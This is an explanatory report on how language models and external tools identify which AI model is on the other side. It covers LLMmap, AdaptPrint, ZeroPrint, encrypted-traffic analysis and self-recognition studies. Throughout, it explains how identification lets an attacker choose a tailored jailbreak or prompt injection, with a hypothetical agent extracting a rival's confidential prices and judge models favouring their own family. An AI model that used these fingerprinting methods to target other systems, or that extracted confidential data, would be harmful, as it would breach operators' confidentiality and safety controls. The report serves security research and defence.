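# AI models that can tell which system they are talking to: security risks and defences

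## What it means for one AI system to identify another

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. At first, people wrote nearly everything these models answered. Now much of it comes from other models, which act for a different person or do a different part of the same job. A model, or software running alongside it, can sometimes work out which model it is talking to and change its behaviour accordingly.

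A manufacturer might use a model to answer its suppliers' questions, with instructions to keep other suppliers' prices confidential. One supplier then sends its own model to get those prices. If the supplier's model doesn't know which system it is dealing with, it can only try one approach after another. If it could tell that the manufacturer uses a particular release of Llama, Meta's line of models, and knew that this release tends to give in to a certain kind of request, it could start there. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) opens with a simpler version of this case as an illustration, in which Model A tries to extract confidential information from Model B. The paper's attack experiments concerned prohibited content rather than confidential information.

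Choi and colleagues define *interlocutor awareness* as a model's capacity to infer the identity and traits of the system it is talking to, and to adapt to them. That other system, whether partner, judge, target or rival, is the model's *counterpart*. The definition combines two abilities that do not always occur together. A model may identify its counterpart and do nothing with the knowledge, or it may adapt very well to a name that somebody else supplied. Choi and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. In one set of experiments, models had to guess who wrote a text. In the other, the researchers told them the counterpart's name and measured what changed. A model that adapts when told the name may not adapt to its own, less certain guess.

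Safety researchers had earlier concentrated on *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of which model it is, what constraints it works under, and whether it is in training, under test or in use. Interlocutor awareness concerns the other party in the conversation. A model could recognise Claude's prose without knowing that it is under test. The two kinds of awareness overlap in *self-recognition*, where a model recognises its own output or a copy of itself, since it must have some grasp of its own habits as well as read the other text. They also overlap when a model identifies its counterpart as a grader, because it then learns that it is being graded.

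### Models, their wrapping and the attacks on them

Users seldom deal with a model on its own. The company behind an application writes a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's input and that the user normally cannot see. An *agent* is a model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results as new text, and repeats this until the task ends. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) call that software the *harness*, which includes the tools, instructions and control loop around the model.

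In a *multi-model pipeline*, one model reads, judges or acts on the output of another. An *LLM judge* is a model that scores or compares other models' outputs; developers use one largely because human graders are expensive. The number of models in a system need not match the number of participants. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, limits its scope to participants that others can address separately. Several such participants may run on one model, and the survey warns that this can make their behaviour correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey excludes a planner and a critic chained inside one participant, but this report includes them because the critic may recognise the planner's text whether or not others can address the two separately.

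Two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks, come up constantly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many weaknesses of LLM applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input that is meant to replace the instructions of its operator or user. The attacker may type the text directly or, in the indirect form, plant it in a web page or document that the model will read later. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. In the example above, the supplier's model would be using direct prompt injection if it tried to override the manufacturer's confidentiality instruction. It would need a jailbreak to get, say, instructions for a weapon.

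### What the observer infers, who the observer is, and what follows

The claim that "models can identify each other" can mean several things, depending partly on how specific the identification has to be. At the coarsest level, the task is only to tell whether a person or a machine is at the other end, which website operators have long worked on. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumes it is a machine and tries to determine which model is driving it. That can mean identifying the model's *family*, a developer's line of models such as GPT or Claude, or its *version*, one release within that line. Choi and colleagues asked only for the family and offered a list to choose from. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) aims to identify the exact version, even distinguishing two releases of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they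 can take in at once.

A model may also have to decide whether another agent is the same type of model as itself. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one model interrogates another agent to decide this, while an impostor has instructions to pass as that type. Choi and colleagues point out that a model's identity could include its size, later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and adopted persona besides its name, but they left these aside.

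How precisely an observer must identify a system depends on the observer's purpose. A website that shows machines a different page from the one it shows people only needs to detect that a visitor is a machine. A judge model that favours its own family only needs to tell whether a text came from that family. An attacker exploiting a weakness that exists in one release but not the next needs to know the version. Results at one level of detail therefore do not carry over to another, and a judge's ability to recognise its own family's prose is poor evidence that an attacker can identify a specific release.

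*Closed-set* identification means choosing among models the identifier already knows. *Open-set* identification also requires it to handle models it was not trained to recognise, ideally by answering "none of these". A multiple-choice test is closed-set, but an observer outside the laboratory may encounter models that are not on its list.

Interlocutor awareness, in the strict sense, belongs to a model taking part in the exchange. *Fingerprinting* is the wider practice of identifying a model from its observable behaviour, and a separate program often does it. LLMmap sends an application a few chosen questions and passes the answers to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Lugoloobi and colleagues put a small script on a web page and used the clicks, scrolls and pauses of visiting agents. In *CAPTA* (2026), a remote service builds its probes into a verification task that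 agents must complete, and never talks to the underlying model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) places the observer on the network, where traffic patterns can reveal which agent somebody is using.

These observers differ in how much they control and how much they can see. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues call fingerprinting *active* when the observer can put its own questions to the model and read the replies, *passive* when it sees only outputs to questions it did not choose, and *blind* when it sees only the effects of those outputs. A server is in the blind position when it receives an agent's requests but cannot see the conversation that produced them. A model in conversation is an active observer almost by default, because it can ask the other system questions.

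Knowing which model is on the other side can also serve both harmful and helpful ends. An attacker can choose a *tailored attack*, built or picked for one identified model, over a *generic* one. A judge can favour a related model, and a negotiating agent can predict how far the other side will yield. But Choi and colleagues also found that models often explained mathematics problems better when they knew which model would have to solve them, and that the weaker solvers gained most. Defenders also want to know which systems attackers are using. In a campaign that Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe, the security firm Palo Alto Networks learned that an attacker was using the model DeepSeek inside a harness called Hermes Agent, because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. *Say Shibboleth* attempts to get the same information without relying on such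 mistakes, by using decoy services that require an attacking agent to write text that could help identify it before it gets what it came for.

### The chain from signal to harm

For identification to do damage, four things have to happen in order.

1. A signal that differs between models reaches the observer.
2. The observer identifies the model correctly from it.
3. The observer has, or can find, some useful knowledge about that model.
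4. The observer acts on this knowledge, and the action works better than what it would have done in ignorance.

The harm occurs only if every step succeeds. In the supplier's case, the manufacturer might send only prices and dates in a fixed format, so that its messages reveal nothing of its model's writing style. The supplier's model might misidentify Llama as GPT, or identify the release correctly but have no information about its weaknesses. It might have that information and not use it. An attempt to exploit a weakness might also fail because the manufacturer keeps other suppliers' prices where its model cannot access them.

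Put as probabilities, with each step conditional on the ones before it:

P(harm through identification) = P(signal) × P(correct identification | signal) × P(useful knowledge | correct identification) × P(effective action | useful knowledge)

Nobody has measured all four terms for one real deployment. Multiplying them still shows why a striking result for one step reveals little about the whole chain. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80% of the time, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. Choi and colleagues' results show how uneven the steps can be. Models identified their own family far better than others, and telling a jailbreaking model the correct name of its target brought no clear overall gain, even though this skipped the first two steps.

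Catalogues of attacks already separate some of these steps. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a list of techniques used against AI systems. The ATLAS technique *Discover AI Model Family* covers finding out what kind of model a target runs, from its documentation or its responses to constructed examples. *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* covers the attacker's probable next step, looking up published work on the weaknesses of that class of model. The observer therefore does not need to know those weaknesses in advance. Choi and colleagues make the same point about models with online search, which can read about a counterpart that appeared after their own training data ended. For such agents, the third link is probably the easiest to supply, so defenders would do better to work on the others.

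The fourth step compares an informed attack with an uninformed one because the risk from identification is only the difference between them. If a generic attack, which needs no identification, succeeds nearly every time, then knowing the model's name adds almost nothing. Some familiar faults also arise without this chain of steps. A judge model that favours a certain turn of phrase will score models that write that way more highly, including its own relatives, without recognising any of them, so hiding the writers' names would not remove the bias.

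### The precedent in network security

Security specialists have worked for decades on a similar problem, identifying which operating system a remote machine runs. Attackers and authorised testers try to find this out early, during the reconnaissance that precedes an attack or test. The network scanner Nmap has been used to estimate it since 1998. According to Nmap's *OS Detection*, the program sends a series of small network messages to the machine, examines practically every bit of the replies, and compares them with a database of more than 2,600 known fingerprints. This works because systems differ in minor technical choices that users don't notice, such as how they respond to malformed messages.

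Nmap's *Remote OS Detection* lists reasons for identifying a remote machine's operating system, and they also apply well to identifying AI systems. One is to find out whether a known flaw is present. For example, one flaw affected unpatched machines running versions 7 to 9 of the Solaris operating system, so a scan that finds version 10 rules it out. Another is to fit the attack to the target, which matters most when a wrong guess crashes the service and leaves no second try. Administrators use the same scan to find their own vulnerable machines before an attacker does, or to catch a device that an employee has plugged in without permission.

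The same chain is visible here, including a weak point between identification and knowledge. Nmap's guide warns that even a correct version number does not always show whether a flaw is present, because distributors often repair old versions without renumbering them.

Language models are hard to identify partly because their replies are partly random. A model picks each next word by a weighted draw, so the same question can get different answers, while an operating system handles the same message in much the same way each time. Hidden instructions also change the replies. A system prompt that demands two formal sentences can suppress the habits that would have identified the model, and the observer does not know what the prompt contains. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese add a third source of variation, the software that many applications put around the model, such as a search step that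 inserts documents into its input. A useful question must therefore draw different answers from different models and similar answers from one model under many configurations. Such questions exist, since LLMmap told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy in its developers' tests.

Network scanning has a partial parallel to the problem of identifying a model through the harness around it. Nmap avoids one family of tests because firewalls reassemble fragmented traffic on its way to the target machine, so the scanner may identify the firewall instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar problem with browsing agents. A classifier trained to recognise models in one harness fell to near chance in another because it had learned the combination of model and harness.

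*Banner grabbing*, the simplest identification method in network security, also works poorly on language models. It means asking a service what it is and reading the label it returns. Language models will often answer when asked, but the answer may be false even if nobody meant to deceive. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese list 14 models that misidentified themselves, including a small Microsoft model that claimed to be GPT-4 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models that named DeepMind as its maker.

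Identifying a model also predicts an attack's success less reliably than identifying an operating system does. A given version of an operating system usually either has a flaw or doesn't, and code written for Linux will not run on the wrong machine. A model's weakness is a matter of how often an attack works, since the same input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the attacker has identified the model correctly. NIST also notes that some attacks *transfer*, meaning that they succeed on models other than the one they were built for, so an attacker may get in even after naming the wrong model.

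Identification between AI models differs most from an Nmap scan in who does the identifying. Somebody has to decide to run Nmap, and the scanned machine does not identify the scanner. A model in conversation may recognise the other system without being asked to, from text it had to read anyway, and the other system may be doing the same to it.

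## How external tools identify a model from its replies

The easiest way to find out which model runs an application is to ask it. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) describe this as the common practice and automate it to test how well it works. One model questions the target about itself, and a second scores each answer by how much it reveals. The questioning continues until an answer names a model or the attempts run out, and then a final model call extracts the name. Across 14 target models, this produced the right name 31.6% of the time. It never worked on Qwen, hardly ever worked on Mixtral, and even on Llama worked only about 41% of the time.

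Most models lack the information to identify themselves. While developing LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues found that only a small subset of models could name themselves or their maker, and these could usually give their family but not their version. Only one, a small Mistral model, gave its exact version. The operator can also override the answer by giving the assistant another name in the system prompt. And many developers train their models partly on text written by other companies' models, most often OpenAI's, so a model can learn to describe itself as ChatGPT.

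A wrong answer can still help to identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claims to be GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, so the mistake separates two models of the same family. Google's Gemma models decline the question in a phrase that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. A fingerprinting tool can therefore ask about a model's origin and use the reply as evidence, whether or not it is true. Questions about the maker worked better than questions about the name, probably because operators rename their assistants more often than they invent a new maker.

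### What a good question has to do

A useful question draws different replies from different models and similar replies from the same model, and LLMmap expresses both properties as formulas. In these formulas, r(v, s, q) is the reply that model version v gives to question q under setting s, and d measures how much two replies differ. The setting consists of the system prompt, the controls on randomness and any software that adds text to the model's input.

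For the first property, the best question q* is the one with the largest average difference (E stands for the average) over pairs of versions v and v′:

q* = argmax over q of E[ d( r(v, q), r(v′, q) ) ]

For the second, it is the one with the smallest average difference over pairs of settings s and s′:

q* = argmin over q of E[ d( r(v, s, q), r(v, s′, q) ) ]

A useful question draws different replies from different models and consistent replies from the same model. Either property is easy to achieve alone. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives an example of each failure. If an observer asks for a poem, the replies vary a great deal between models, but they vary almost as much when one model answers twice. If the observer asks for a well-known fact, each model's replies are stable, but every model gives the same one. Useful questions fall between these extremes, giving a model enough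 freedom to show its habits but not so much that its own replies vary widely.

Pasquini and colleagues used the formulas as an aim rather than solving them directly. They collected about 50 promising questions, some their own and some written by ChatGPT on the same pattern, and searched for a combination that identified models well. Several types proved useful. Models often invent answers to questions about their training data or last update, but different models invent different answers. Requests that a model should refuse help because refusals have characteristic wording and a model refuses under almost any system prompt. Ethical and politically charged questions exploit the training behind these refusals but draw longer answers, which give the tool more text to analyse. Input that mixes several languages shows which one the model replies in.

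Some questions that are nearly useless alone proved valuable in combination. Strings of random characters, for example, seldom distinguish models, but they can separate a few that the other questions cannot. This is a reason to choose the questions as a set, since the eight best individual questions may all reveal the same habit.

### LLMmap, step by step

LLMmap (2024) is the starting point for this work, and researchers compare later tools against it. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on simulated applications, drawing 75 random settings for each of 42 model versions. Each setting combined a system prompt with two controls on randomness, and about a fifth also included either retrieved documents or a template that made the model reason in stages. The researchers put their eight questions to each simulated application and labelled the replies with the model that wrote them. They tested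 the tool with system prompts and templates that had not appeared in training, so it could not succeed by memorising how a model behaves under one particular prompt.

LLMmap gets from replies to a name in four steps.

1. A ready-made embedding model converts each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A further layer compresses each question and its reply into a single list of 384 numbers.
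3. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, compares the eight lists with one another and combines them into one. The order of the questions makes no difference.
4. In the closed-set version, a last layer turns the combined list into a choice among the 42 names. In the open-set version, the combined list serves as a *signature*, and the tool looks for the nearest signature in a database.

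The part that needs training takes up about 30 megabytes, so the tool runs on an ordinary computer. Because it does not need access to a model's internal workings, it can identify proprietary models such as GPT and Claude as well as models that anybody can download.

The open-set version trains on two sets of replies at a time. The network learns to give them similar signatures if they came from the same model under different settings, and dissimilar ones if they came from different models. A user can then add a newly released model by running the eight questions on it and storing the resulting signature. Nmap's database of operating systems grows in much the same way.

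With all eight questions, the closed-set version picked the right model 95.3% of the time. The first three questions alone gave about 90%, and accuracy levelled off after eight. The tool did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, which Abacus.AI had made by training the same model further. This confusion may not matter to an attacker if both models share the weakness in question, but it would matter more to someone checking which licence applies.

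The open-set version was less accurate, at 91% for models included in its training. In a harder test, closer to how people would use the tool, Pasquini and colleagues left one model out of training and added only its signature to the database, repeating this for each of the 42 models. Average accuracy fell to 81.2%, and accuracy for one Qwen model fell to about 72%. This test still requires the new model's signature to be in the database. To detect when no stored signature matches, the researchers added a separate classifier, which was right in just over 82% of cases.

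The special questions save time, but LLMmap can work without them. Pasquini and colleagues also trained it on sets of 30 everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or summarising a paragraph, drawn at random from a public collection. Accuracy rose more slowly but still reached 90% with enough requests. An observer may therefore be able to identify a model from an ordinary conversation.

The researchers ran these tests in applications that they simulated or hosted themselves. One was a local copy of the chat interface HuggingChat, where a correct identification by LLMmap was the first stage of a demonstration attack. The 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how easily today's models can be told apart.

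### AdaptPrint: starting from what the service said

AdaptPrint, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to correct two weaknesses of fixed questions. First, a medical or shopping assistant may refuse a question outside its field, or a filter may block the question before it reaches the model. Second, a long system prompt can shape the reply more than the question does. Earlier tools record how each known model answers, often under plain settings, and look for the same behaviour in the service. If 2,000 characters of instructions have changed how the service's model writes, its replies may no longer match the record.

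AdaptPrint uses the service's own reply as the reference. An auxiliary model first writes a question that suits the service's field and leads the answer along one predictable line of reasoning, such as a comparison whose outcome depends on the customer's needs. The service answers under its hidden settings. AdaptPrint then runs every candidate model with the same neutral system prompt and the lowest randomness setting, and compares the candidates with the service using three kinds of probe.

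*Direct probing* puts the original question to each candidate model and compares the replies. *Continuation probing* gives each candidate the first part of the service's reply, has it write the rest, and compares that with what the service wrote next. It does this from three points in the reply and keeps the two best scores, because some points are uninformative. *Follow-up probing* sends the service and the candidates the earlier exchange and a second question that builds on the service's reply.

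Tools use continuations and follow-ups because the service's reply already reflects the tone, format and level of detail set by the hidden system prompt. A candidate model that continues this text tends to adopt the same style without seeing the prompt, so more of the remaining difference comes from the model itself. Li and colleagues tested this on four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. They collected 50 replies from each and measured, word by word, how predictable each reply was to every model. A model's own replies were generally the most predictable to it. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only four models and one system prompt.

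AdaptPrint scores each candidate by averaging two measures of similarity. One compares meaning, using embeddings as LLMmap does. The other compares wording by dividing the number of short word sequences that both replies contain by the number that appear in either. AdaptPrint then picks the candidate with the highest total over the three kinds of probe.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. With three initial questions per service, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top three in 90.3%. The top-three figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can try several tailored attacks. Each of the three kinds of probe identified between 62% and 68% of the targets alone, and any two together identified between 74% and 76%, so each kind improves accuracy. The cost averaged about four cents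 per target.

AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, which writes much longer replies than the other models. The wording score counts every extra phrase as a difference, so genuine MiMo replies scored as a poor match for MiMo. With a score that ignores the extra length, AdaptPrint identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but accuracy over all models fell to 32.4%. Accuracy also fell substantially when the researchers replaced a tailored question with one from a standard programming test.

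AdaptPrint gives no answer when the best candidate's score is too close to the runner-up's, because a high score means little if another model scores almost as high. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications, and no setting avoids this trade-off. AdaptPrint also has difficulty with models that have had extra training. In tests of two third-party models derived from Llama 3.1, each run under six randomness settings, it identified the right parent in 8 of 12 cases.

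Nearly all of this evidence comes from services that Li and colleagues configured themselves. The exception was a programming chatbot on the platform Poe that states which model it uses, and AdaptPrint identified that model correctly after two questions. Li and colleagues also assume that the same model answers every question. Some services send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so the tool may be comparing replies from two models.

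### Why 95.3% and 80.6% cannot be compared

AdaptPrint's 80.6% and LLMmap's 95.3% come from very different tests, so they are not directly comparable. When Li and colleagues ran LLMmap in their own test, it ranked the right model first in only 36.6% of cases.

The system prompts account for part of this. Ten of the 18 came from public collections of prompts for real services and are, on average, about eight times as long as the other eight, most of which came from LLMmap's own test. The models differ too, since most of the 27 candidates appeared after LLMmap. The largest difference is probably in the reference data. LLMmap's developers trained it on every candidate under 75 settings, whereas the 36.6% comes from a comparison in which each candidate's record was built with a single general system prompt. When Li and colleagues built the records from all the other system prompts in the test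 and cut the list to 12 candidates, LLMmap's score rose to 57.4%. AdaptPrint reached 87.0% on the same 12 candidates.

Bhardwaj and Mishra rebuilt LLMmap for 14 models and wrote new system prompts, because the original paper had printed only examples. Their version identified the correct model 72% to 75% of the time, despite having a third as many models to choose from. But they trained it on replies from the lower half of the randomness range and tested it on the upper half, which makes the task harder.

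The same method scored between 37% and 95% across these tests. AdaptPrint's figure is the better guide for a specialised service with long instructions, and LLMmap's is better for a lightly configured application whose model is certainly on the list. But only AdaptPrint's developers have reported results for it. LLMmap did worse in both later tests than in its developers' own, so AdaptPrint's figure may also fall when other researchers set the conditions.

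### How much each further reply adds

All these tools rely on adding up weak clues. Suppose that there are 27 equally likely candidates, and that each reply is five times likelier under the true model than under any of the 26 rivals. If the replies are independent, the probability of the true model after n replies is

P = 5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 26)

The observer has about a 16% chance of being right about the model after one reply, 49% after two and 83% after three, although no single reply is conclusive.

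Identification takes more replies when one of the candidates is closely related to the true model. Suppose that one of the 26 rivals is a sibling, and that each reply is only 1.2 times as likely under the true model as under the sibling. The probability assigned to the true model is then about 56% after three replies and takes ten replies to reach 86%. The observer rules out the other 25 rivals well before then, and the remaining doubt is between the two siblings. LLMmap has roughly this problem telling Llama and Smaug apart.

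Real tools also gain less from further replies than the formula predicts, because the replies aren't independent. With one question, AdaptPrint was right about 62% of the time on average. If we use that as the probability in the formula, a second, equally strong and independent question would raise it above 98%. Measured accuracy was 75.5% with two questions and 80.6% with three. The same hidden system prompt influences every reply from a service, so if it makes one model sound like another in one reply, it will tend to do so again in the next. Some models are also harder to recognise than others, whatever the question. Asking more questions averages out the randomness in the replies but does little about either of these problems.

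It therefore helps to choose questions that add something new. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to choose them. Their program picked questions one at a time from a pool of 50. At the end of each attempt, it trained LLMmap's classifier on the chosen set and received a reward for accuracy, minus a penalty for using more questions than necessary. It settled on three questions, which identified the right model in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%) in the final test, compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions picked at random from the same pool.

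This shows that choosing questions well helps, but the test was easy. It covered only nine models, all small and freely available, and the researchers varied the randomness controls but not the system prompts, which make identification hard in practice. More than a third of the improvement came from a single model, SmolLM2, and even the random questions did well. When the same researchers ran LLMmap on these nine models, it identified them correctly in 178 of 180 attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that three learned questions would match LLMmap's eight on a real application.

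A tool can also combine different kinds of evidence. Bhardwaj and Mishra trained a second classifier, based on the text model ModernBERT, on ordinary replies to 5,000 user requests. This passive classifier was right 70.8% of the time from one reply and 79.4% from ten. Their version of LLMmap improved less over the same range, from 71.8% to 74.4%. They then took a weighted average of the probabilities the two classifiers gave to each model. The combination was right 80.5% of the time with one reply of each kind and 86.5% with ten.

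The combined tool does better because the two classifiers make different mistakes. On Qwen, LLMmap was right about 70% of the time and the passive classifier about 87%, while the two together reached about 92%. The passive result also shows that an observer who cannot question the model, such as a company reading the logs of software that its staff use, can identify it about as well as one who sends LLMmap's questions.

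Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, introduce ZeroPrint, a tool designed to get more information from each exchange. It replaces some words in a question without changing its meaning, and records how the reply changes. The pattern of changes serves as the fingerprint. They argue that a model's output loses information about its *weights*, the internal numbers set in training, because each layer of the network compresses what passes through it, and that the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input preserves more of this information. For a single artificial neuron, and using an approximation, they prove that this sensitivity carries at least four times as much information about the weight as the output does.

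A language model is far more complex than one neuron, and ZeroPrint can only estimate the sensitivity from outside, but the idea does seem to help. In Li and colleagues' test, ZeroPrint scored 48.1% and LLMmap scored 36.6%. With records from many system prompts, ZeroPrint reached 78.2%, within nine points of AdaptPrint. Shao and colleagues designed ZeroPrint for developers who suspect that somebody has copied their model. They note that comparing the weights themselves is almost perfectly reliable. An observer who sees only replies loses much of that reliability.

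### Identification from encrypted traffic

An observer may be able to identify a model without reading its replies. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) considers an observer on the network between user and service, such as an internet provider. Encryption hides the words from this observer but not the size, direction and timing of the data packets. These carry information about the model because services usually send a reply piece by piece, as the model writes it. The size of the pieces reflects how the model divides up text and which words it produces, and the gaps between them reflect how fast it runs.

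The researchers ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own server. They sent 60 prompts to each model 100 times, which gave 60,000 exchanges, and summarised the traffic of each exchange in 168 statistics. A standard classifier identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across the ten models. In a separate test, accuracy was 98.5% with five candidate models and 92.2% with twenty.

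Most of the information that identifies the model is in *bursts*, unbroken runs of packets in one direction. In a version of the test with fewer exchanges, burst statistics alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% for all 168 statistics together. The total amount of traffic and its direction identified it only about 30% of the time.

However, the classifier recognises the whole serving system, not just the model. Two of the ten models share the same underlying network, Qwen3-14B, and differ only in later training, yet the classifier almost always recognised both. It most often confused two models of quite different design. The smallest burst in a reply also had a nearly constant size for each model, with eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the serving software could explain this. If so, part of the 97.7%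 comes from software that could differ when another company runs the same model.

The study can't settle the point, because all ten models ran on one server. The test was also closed-set, and the observer always knew where one exchange ended and the next began. Accuracy fell when the wording of the prompts or the model's level of randomness differed from training. To identify models on a commercial service, an observer would probably need labelled traffic from that service for each model, and new labelled traffic whenever the provider changed its software.

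## How well models identify each other unaided

A model in conversation usually has no trained classifier, so it must rely on the other system's text and whatever it learned about other models during training. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested how well models can identify a text's source this way, and their main results seem to contradict one another. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no general ability in models to recognise even their own answers. Choi and colleagues found that models recognise their own family well and GPT to some extent. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that models barely beat chance at naming a text's author. Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare each result with the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

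### The three experiments

Davidson and colleagues adapted the kind of security question a bank might ask to check a caller's identity. They had each of ten models write questions whose answers would help it tell its own replies from another model's. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer to a question from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker. They also varied the order of the answers, because models often favour answers in a particular position. Claude 3 Opus, for example, tended to pick the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first.

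Accuracy with five answers is not directly comparable with accuracy with two, so the researchers converted one into the other with a simple statistical model. It assumes that each answer gets a hidden score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the AI model picks the answer with the highest score. The scores average X for the AI model's own answers and 0 for other models' answers, so an X of 0 means it is guessing. With two answers, the expected accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so an X of 1 gives about 76%. After this conversion, the tests with two, three and five answers gave similar results for many of the ten AI models.

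Some models picked their own answer more than 90% of the time on particular questions. But at most five models did so more than 70% of the time on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Models often succeeded because they had an obvious habit. Llama 3 70B, for instance, tends to begin by complimenting the user or expressing excitement. When answers were limited to 100 words, it recognised its own answer 80% of the time if the answer opened this way, and 67% of the time if it went straight to the point.

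When asked to pick out its own answer from two, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell two texts apart should score 50%, so GPT-3.5 could evidently distinguish them, but it usually claimed Opus's answer as its own. The same general pattern appeared when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred. The researchers concluded that models pick the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it.

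Choi and colleagues had nine models from five families read single replies to mathematics problems, coding tasks, requests for summaries, ordinary chat, and moral and political questions. For each reply, the models chose between GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "cannot identify". They scored highest on their own family, with accuracy above 90% in many cases. They found exact versions much harder to identify. On code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right release at most 26% of the time for any of four targets, and never for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which belongs to its own family. It put Haiku in the right size class 75% of the time, but did so no more than 25% of the time for targets from other families.

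Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model then tried to name the author of every text from a list of the ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts. The researchers also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, below the 90% that a model would have scored by always answering "no".

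### What a model can score without reading the text

Choi and colleagues' main measure, F1, is meant to expose fixed answers of this kind. It combines precision and recall. For the answer "GPT", these are:

precision = correct "GPT" answers / all "GPT" answers

recall = correct "GPT" answers / all texts that GPT models wrote

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Choi and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.37 for GPT models identifying GPT on mathematics, but a model could get almost the same score by answering "GPT" every time. Two of the nine target models were GPT models, so if each target supplied the same number of texts, as the study's design implies, GPT wrote two ninths of them. Always answering "GPT" would then give a recall of 1, a precision of 2/9 (about 0.22) and an F1 of about 0.36.

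The other figures for GPT models also support this explanation. In a check on the order of the options, their F1 was 0.34 for GPT, 0.02 for Claude, 0.01 for Mistral, and zero for DeepSeek and Llama, so they hardly ever identified another family correctly. Many models reached accuracy above 90% on their own family's texts, which is consistent with this explanation because accuracy on one family's texts is recall, and a model that always names its own family has perfect recall for it. Bai and colleagues observed this behaviour directly in a later GPT model, GPT-4.1, which named itself as the author of every text.

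In the same check, the Claude models scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, which is better than a fixed answer can explain. A model that ignores the text can score at most 0.36 for either family, or about 0.31 for each if it divides its answers equally between them. The Claude models also scored 0.26 for Mistral, where blind guessing could reach only 0.20 because there was just one Mistral target. That score fell to 0.20 when the researchers shuffled the options, but the scores for Claude and GPT changed little. So the Claude models got some information from the text, but not much. An F1 of 0.42 could mean, for example, that a model identifies 70% of Claude's texts but is wrong 70% of the time when it answers "Claude".

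Precision matters most to an attacker, who has to act on the answer. If a model labels every text "GPT", its answer gives the attacker no new information. The label could still often be right in practice if most applications of a certain type run on GPT, but the attacker could make the same guess from market share alone, and hiding the target's writing style would not help the defender.

The three studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models have favourite answers, so they score high on self-recognition when the favourite is their own family, but near chance when the test counts every model equally. The results may also differ because Bai and colleagues asked for an exact version and Choi and colleagues for a family, although Bai and colleagues saw no improvement when they asked for families in a small preliminary test.

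The two studies still disagree about how well models identify themselves. Choi and colleagues found that every family, including Llama and DeepSeek, scored best at identifying itself, but only four or five of the ten models that Bai and colleagues tested ever named themselves. The studies used different models and prompts. Choi and colleagues gave the models a list of features to analyse and, in most tasks, asked for that analysis before the answer, while Bai and colleagues asked only for a name. Neither study tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them matters.

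### Training cut-offs, reasoning and longer conversations

A model might recognise a counterpart because its training data included that counterpart's writing or descriptions of it. Choi and colleagues looked for this by comparing each target's release date with the identifier's training cut-off, the date its training data end. Accuracy averaged 33.8% for targets released before the cut-off and 14.9% for those released after it.

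Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time among the five families, and about 17% among all six options. Models therefore did worse than chance on newer targets, perhaps partly because "cannot identify" counts as a wrong answer. Even on older targets, they were wrong about two thirds of the time.

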